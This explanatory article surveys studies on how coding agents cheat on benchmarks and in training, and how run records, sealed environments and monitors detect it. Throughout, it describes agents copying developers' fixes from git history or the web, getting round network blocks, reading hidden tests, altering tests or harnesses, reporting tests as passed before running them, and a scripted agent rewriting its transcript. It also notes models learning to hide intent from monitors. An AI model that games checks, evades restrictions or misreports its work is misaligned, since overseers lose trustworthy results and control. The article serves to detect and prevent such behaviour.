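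This happened because the task repositories still contained later commits. Poolside removed them, but agents then looked for the original projects on GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the harness needed it to install software, and agents had legitimate reasons to read other libraries' code. With GitHub blocked, agents tried web archives, package registries and other code-hosting sites. Poolside couldn't turn off web access everywhere because some tasks need it, such as one that starts by downloading a video. Telling the model not to copy solutions reduced the hacking but didn't eliminate it.

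Removing later commits is the easiest of these measures, and its effect depends on the model and the set-up. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro from 57.5% to 50.6%. Cursor's stricter harness, which also restricted the network, lowered the same model's score by less than one point. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Multilingual and found that none improved after the commits were removed, while Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points.

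Weaker models may depend more on the leak. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that Qwen3.6 27B scored about 17 points higher when instructed to inspect the history than when the later commits were removed. The finding that agents could have solved most of the tasks they copied may therefore apply only to strong models.

Benchmark designers have three main ways to close off the history:

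- Delete only the later commits. An honest agent can still trace when a bug appeared, but the designer has to find every branch, tag and leftover object that contains the fix.
- Replace the whole history with one commit. Cursor does this, as does the harness in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026). In a variant that kept the history, one agent found the developers' fix with a single search for the issue number. A one-commit repository is easier to secure, but it removes the old commits that honest debugging uses.
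- Forbid the commands that read history. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes failing an otherwise successful run if its record contains `git log` or `git show`. That rule would fail the honest agent in the date example.

For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues removed the fixes from the history and allowed the agent to contact only the server running its model. When they left the network open for comparison, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, a hack that leaves no trace in the final state. With the network closed, some agents that couldn't download a software library built a fake one outside the submitted patch. These runs passed in the agent's own container but failed in a clean one, so a clean rebuild can catch this hack.

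Blocking network access can also fail. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of training episodes and downloaded data that shortened its task.

Even a secure environment doesn't stop agents from looking. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including Linux. The network was blocked, the history contained no later commits, and the agents could read files but not change them. Nearly every model still searched for the answer. Gui grades these searches by how far they depart from normal engineering:

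| Severity | Where the agent looked |
|---|---|
| Low | Later commits, through ordinary version-control commands |
| High | Git's internal storage, for commits that no branch or tag points to |
| Critical | The rest of the machine, for newer source code or hidden tests, and the limits of the sandbox itself |

The attempts came mostly on the harder tasks. No model searched when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice or to add a file-type label. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that a fix existed, tried and failed to download it, and then worked out a fix from the code. A check of the final state would show only the fix it worked out, not the attempted download.

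Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. The study didn't train any models, so it doesn't test that explanation. It also found almost no suspicious behaviour by Opus 4.8, which copied so often in Cursor's audit. The scaffolds and tasks were different, and Gui's agents had no web access, so Opus may search less when there is no easy source. A low rate in a sealed environment is weak evidence of how the same model behaves with web access.

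### Is a close match evidence of copying?

A patch that matches the reference fix is stronger evidence of copying when honest agents would rarely write the same code. Nearly every competent programmer would fix the date parser by swapping the same two words, so a match there is almost no evidence of copying.

Suppose 10% of agents copy, and every copied patch matches exactly. If half of the honest agents would also write that patch, about 18% of matching patches would be copies: 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5). If only one honest agent in 1,000 would write it, about 99% would be copies. Long fixes with arbitrary names, comments and ordering are closer to the second case.

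OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce from memory the reference fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain SWE-bench Verified tasks. An unusual comment in a patch can therefore show that the patch isn't independent, but not whether the agent looked up the fix during the run.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted a Django patch that matched the developers' fix, including its explanatory comments. The match was suspicious, but the convincing evidence was in the transcript. The agent had opened the developers' commit, noted that its own copy of the code lacked the fix, and then written the same patch.

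Shen and colleagues measured memorisation by comparing agents' security patches with the developers' fixes. On average, 25% of the patches were extremely similar to the fixes, and the researchers treat these as likely memorised. Their similarity score ignores comments and exact values in the code so that small changes can't disguise a copy. But because those details are arbitrary, matches between them are the best evidence that two solutions weren't reached independently. In the main example, the agent and the developers added the same boundary check in the same place, but with different comments and error messages. The agent may have remembered the fix, or the check may simply have been the obvious repair.

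Agents produced more of these close matches than the same models did without an agent's tools. Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing more of the code helps a model recall the fix. Seeing more code might equally help the model work out the correct fix.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) also compares solutions from separate sessions, on the theory that a model that remembers an answer will keep giving it. Half of its contamination score comes from similarity to the reference fix, and the other half from how little the solutions vary. An honest repair of the date parser would look memorised on both measures, because the repair leaves so little room for variation.

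A patch that differs from the reference fix may still be a copy, because an agent can read the fix and rewrite it. Similarity scores can help an auditor decide which trajectories to read first, but a low score doesn't rule out copying.

### When does retrieval matter?

Retrieval spoils a benchmark meant to measure how well agents fix bugs. In Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max led Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the stricter one, so more than half of its apparent advantage disappeared. Composer 2.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting in the standard harness, but 3.6 points lower in the stricter one.

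Rewarding a copied fix during training encourages the model to search for answers, which fails when nobody has fixed the bug. Ludwig and colleagues ran agents on DeepSWE, whose tasks were written from scratch. Given the usual instructions, the agents attempted shortcuts in more than half of their runs, but no model solved more than 7.7% of its runs that way.

Someone who needs a bug fixed may be glad if the agent finds the developers' own fix, which other people have already reviewed and used. Jain accepts that some benchmarks should allow web access because finding and using such information is part of the job. Adams and colleagues describe a borderline case in which an agent working on a graphics task found a similar program on its author's website and used it for inspiration. They don't consider this outright cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering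 skill.

Even a satisfied user may want to know where the fix came from, because if the developers have already released it, upgrading the library could be better than maintaining a private copy.

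## What does a record of the run add to final-state checks?

The patch may not show that an agent copied the developers' date fix. But unless the agent has memorized the fix, it has to open a file or contact a server to get it, and a record of the run can capture that event. Command screening already uses one such record, the text of the agent's commands. Several newer systems also record what the commands did, and some keep that record where the agent can't change it.

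### Recording events instead of command text

If the agent runs a helper script that came with a software package, the command log contains one line with the script's name, whether the script tidies a file or downloads the developers' fix. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by recording system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. The tool runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and covers every program the agent starts, including the separate programs that Atinafu and Cohen's file log could miss.

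Four kinds of evidence are especially useful for judging a run:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File accesses | The agent opened hidden tests or a reference fix | Whether the agent used what it read |
| Network requests | A program contacted a code-hosting site | What it downloaded, if the traffic is encrypted |
| Test executions | Which tests ran, when, and with what result | Whether the tests were any good |
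| File hashes after each step | The agent altered a test and later restored it | Why the agent did so |

Bühler and colleagues ran a coding agent on 77 tasks, three times each, with three models. On tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent read the grading files in 7% of cases and did work unrelated to the task in 18%. Reading a grading file doesn't prove that the agent benefited, so a reviewer still has to compare what it read with what it wrote next. The monitoring didn't significantly slow the agent down.

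### Can the agent edit the record?

Many deployments store the transcript on the machine where the agent works, so the agent can change it. Ghosh built the *Truthgate* system to prevent this. The agent works in a container, and a program outside the container signs a log of every tool call. The host machine counts network packets and, after the container stops, copies out the files and runs the tests itself. In later experiments, the host also hashed the files after every tool call.

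Ghosh demonstrated the risk with eight scripted agents. One of them read a fake password file and tried to send its contents out. Another did the same and then rewrote its own transcript to hide it. A simple keyword-based judge flagged only the first agent when it read the agent's copy of the transcript, but flagged both when it read a copy kept outside the container. Most of the protection therefore came from where the log was stored. Signing the log also made later changes detectable, and verification failed when Ghosh deleted the incriminating entries.

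The demonstration shows only what an agent could do. In 40 runs with the same opportunity, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never touched its transcript.

Those 40 runs also show why a reliable record still needs interpretation. A model judge caught the only special-cased solution, which the fixed rules missed. Only the packet counter detected a network attempt, but the likely cause was a package manager checking for updates. In five runs, the agent reported passing tests before it had run them, and later corrected the report. The rules at first misjudged four of these reports because they counted a chain of commands as a passing test if the last command succeeded. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the record rather than be replaced by it.

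Telling Sonnet that the session was recorded reduced cheating from 24 of 60 impossible tasks to 6. To test whether Sonnet would move its cheating elsewhere, Ghosh gave it a second shell and falsely said that this shell was unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on four tasks, and hashes taken after each call showed that it hadn't written any of the four special cases through the second shell. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest shift of cheating to that shell.

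An outsider may want more assurance than a signature gives. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of who can audit the logs that agent software writes, requires a log that outsiders can check against something the software didn't write, such as a second party's log, so a log signed only by the software doesn't qualify. Ghosh acknowledges a related gap in Truthgate, whose signed records don't prove who held the signing keys. A company auditing its own agents may accept that gap, but a public leaderboard that relies on developers' own records has more reason not to.

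### How much does infrastructure evidence improve detection?

Zheng and colleagues describe two runs of a task in which agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent built a program to match the records. The other downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Both received full marks, because the tests checked only the submitted file.

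BenchShield, their system, records events such as a hidden file becoming visible to the agent or the harness collecting the score. Its 96% accuracy, which leaves out the runs without a verdict, breaks down as follows:

| Kind of run | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution, no known weakness used | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent on a task with a known weakness | 37 | 3 | 10 |
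| Replay of a known hack | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The first row is the easiest because it involves the task's own solution instead of an agent's attempt. BenchShield identified 50 of the 60 hacks (83%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 84 runs without hacks (3.6%). If those rates held where 3% of runs contained a hack, only about 42% of the runs it flagged would contain one.

The comparison with a transcript-only judge probably overstates the value of the extra evidence. That judge made yes-or-no decisions on a separate sample of 40 runs and was right 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the other runs. Its definition of hacking may have differed from the human reviewers' definition. Ghosh's judge caught all 55 hacks from full transcripts, although those tasks were much simpler.

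BenchShield still depends partly on command text. Its recorder can't observe what happens inside the agent's container, so it reconstructs the agent's actions from the log of tool calls. It searches each shell command for file names and web addresses, and doesn't clear a run if it can't interpret a command. It misses some direct network connections. Recording system calls, as Bühler and colleagues do, could capture some of the activity that BenchShield can't observe.

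A file's history can also provide evidence of intent. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, an agent had to write a program to plan movements for a simulated two-legged robot. The program made the robot almost weightless before the test, so nearly any movement would pass. A careful reader could have found this in the final code. But the earlier versions showed the agent correcting a file path so that the change would take effect during the test, which is hard to explain as an accident.

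### Training a model against a monitor

In June 2026, the Qwen Team reported in *The Verification Horizon* how recorded behaviour could affect the reward itself. They first reviewed training runs by a Qwen-Turbo model and compared the pass rates of runs that showed different behaviours:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 59.99% |
| Retrieved an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
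| Searched outside sources for the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searched the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Chose a patch by reasoning about the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitted code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Altered tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Altered the harness or its settings | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Retrieval was the only behaviour with a pass rate far above the average. The team had removed later commits from the repositories and blocked network access on tasks that didn't need it, which may explain why searching the history brought no advantage. Retrieval may not have caused the higher pass rate, because agents may find published solutions more often for easy or well-known tasks. Some categories also include honest work, such as reading old commits.

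The team then built a monitor that checked each run's commands, network accesses, Git operations, opened and edited files, and final patch. It looked for specific patterns, such as a search for the developers' original change, and a match reduced the model's reward. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent examined a sample of runs for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list of patterns.

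The next table compares a model trained without the monitor to one trained with it. A hacked pass is a run that passed the tests and triggered the monitor. A clean pass is a run that passed without triggering it, so the two rates add up to the ordinary pass rate.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with | Hacked passes, without → with | All passes, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
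| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

On average, clean passes rose by 20 points while the ordinary pass rate fell by nearly 8. A leaderboard based only on the tests would therefore have ranked the monitored model lower. The 20-point rise isn't purely a gain in skill, because the clean score counts every hacked pass as a failure, even though the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

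A more basic problem is that the monitor used in training also defines "clean". A model can raise its clean score either by giving up shortcuts or by finding ones the monitor doesn't recognise, and these figures can't distinguish the two. Updating the monitor's patterns makes unrecognised shortcuts less likely, but the same team decides what to add through its review process. Ghosh cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained too hard against a monitor of its reasoning learned to hide its intent and kept hacking.

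As an independent check, evaluators could run both models in a sealed environment with no later commits and no network access. Retrieval would then be impossible, so the ordinary pass rates would compare the models more fairly. People, or a second monitor that had never influenced the reward, could also review a random sample of the clean passes.

A team could select for cheating that its monitor misses, even without training a model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives two examples: a harness that keeps the least suspicious of several runs, and a release process that favours the prompts with the fewest flags.

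The model's internal states may also provide evidence to whoever runs the model. Jiang and colleagues combined these states with features of the final files and reached a mean AUC of 0.997, adding only 8 milliseconds of monitoring time. The file features alone had already done nearly as well on the same kind of task. Jiang and colleagues suggest using the internal states as a training signal, which would require the same kind of independent check.

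### What planted shortcuts can measure

A file-access log makes it possible to measure one kind of cheating without a judge. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. A file watcher recorded every attempt to read or change the planted files, and any access counted as a hack. They ran five models on every task under five different instructions, three of which appear here:

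| Model | No warning | General warning against hacking | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

A final-state check would miss most of this, because reading a file doesn't change it. But the first column is a doubtful measure of cheating. The paper describes a notice in the folder as telling agents not to explore it, yet the notice as printed in the paper only explains what the files are for. So an agent that received no warning may have broken no explicit rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

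Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds on all reward hacking, because the watcher misses any shortcut they didn't plant. The planted files may also be much easier to find than natural leaks. Half of the first accesses to these files came in the first quarter of the run, perhaps while the agent was still looking around. In the mostly unplanted hacks that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through, after legitimate work. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

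Results on other benchmarks give a stronger reason not to generalise. When Roth and colleagues tested four of the models, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of *ImpossibleBench* tasks but on at most 2% of *EvilGenie* tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*.

An earlier study with text-based games, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), found similar variation. The researchers planted hidden solutions, faulty game rules and files containing an opponent's instructions. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a faulty rule in 28% of its trials. The researchers warn that an agent may open a planted file out of curiosity. Planted shortcuts are therefore useful for comparing instructions or testing whether a monitor detects a known event, but they give a poor estimate of how often agents cheat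 in general.

### A combined procedure, from cheapest to most expensive

The recorder has to start before the agent does, even though reviewing the record comes last. Storing it costs little compared with reading it, and nobody can reconstruct a missing network log afterwards. With that in place, an auditor can work through four checks:

1. Rebuild the result in a clean environment with the original tests and settings. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a separate test environment alone would close 82% to 95% of the exposed tasks for each of four kinds of weakness. It would not help with tests that are too weak or a harness that treats a crash as a pass.

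2. Run held-out tests. A failure is enough to deny credit but not to accuse the agent of cheating.

3. Audit the diff. For a failed run, this can separate a hard-coded answer from an honest mistake. For a passing run, it can find shortcuts that the held-out tests didn't cover.

4. Review the record of the run. For a correct date patch, the remaining question is where it came from, and the auditor can look for access to the later commit, the hidden tests or the project's website.

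The last step can start with fixed checks. BenchShield's take under two minutes per run and need no model, while its full process with model auditors costs $5 to $10 per run, or $5,000 to $10,000 for 1,000 runs. An auditor could apply fixed checks to every record, then pay for a full review only of runs that passed or looked suspicious.

Auditors also need to fully review a random sample of the remaining runs, because otherwise they can't estimate how much the quicker checks miss. To count attempted hacks as well as effective ones, they also need to review runs that fail their tests.

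### Adapting the procedure to different uses

Benchmark designers have the most information. They know the reference fix and where the hidden tests are, so they can write narrow rules for access to those exact files and pages. They should still seal the environment first, because it is easier to prevent an agent from copying a fix than to prove that it did. Because a published score may depend on a few dozen disputed runs, it also makes sense to review the record of every passing run and report attempted access separately.

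Training may produce far too many runs to review each one carefully. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a layered approach. The developers removed later commits, tested each patch in a separate environment, and had a model judge look for hacking in the submissions that passed. Successful hacks received no reward. The developers also checked runs of the same task for nearly identical patches with different grades, which can point to an unreliable test or interference with the grader.

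Errors have different consequences in training because the model learns from them. It learns to avoid honest work, such as tracing a bug through old commits, if the monitor wrongly flags that work, and it learns to cheat if the monitor misses a hack. Training therefore needs a check that never affects the reward, such as a separate monitor or a sealed set of tasks, to show whether the main monitor still works.

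Everyday development usually has no reference fix and no hidden tests. Many teams can still do a clean rebuild, because they already use a service that tests each proposed change on a fresh machine. The agent must not be able to change that service's settings, and the service should run the original tests as well as the edited ones. If an original test fails, a person can decide whether the task was meant to change the behaviour it checks.

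The developer or a second model can replace the hidden tests by writing a few new ones from the request, without showing them to the agent. The judgment then depends more on the diff audit, starting with deleted tests, weaker assertions and changed settings. Copying a published fix may be acceptable, so the record can instead be used to check whether the tests that the agent says it ran did run and pass on the final code, and whether the agent switched off a required review during the run.

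The agent's own account is also useful. Ghosh's agents disclosed every special case when asked for a final report, though agents that expect a penalty for honesty might not. Over longer periods, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking whether test results still match independent measures of quality. A team could compare the share of agent changes that pass with the share it later has to repair or reverse. If the pass rate rises but the rate of repairs and reversals doesn't fall, the tests may no longer measure what the team cares about.
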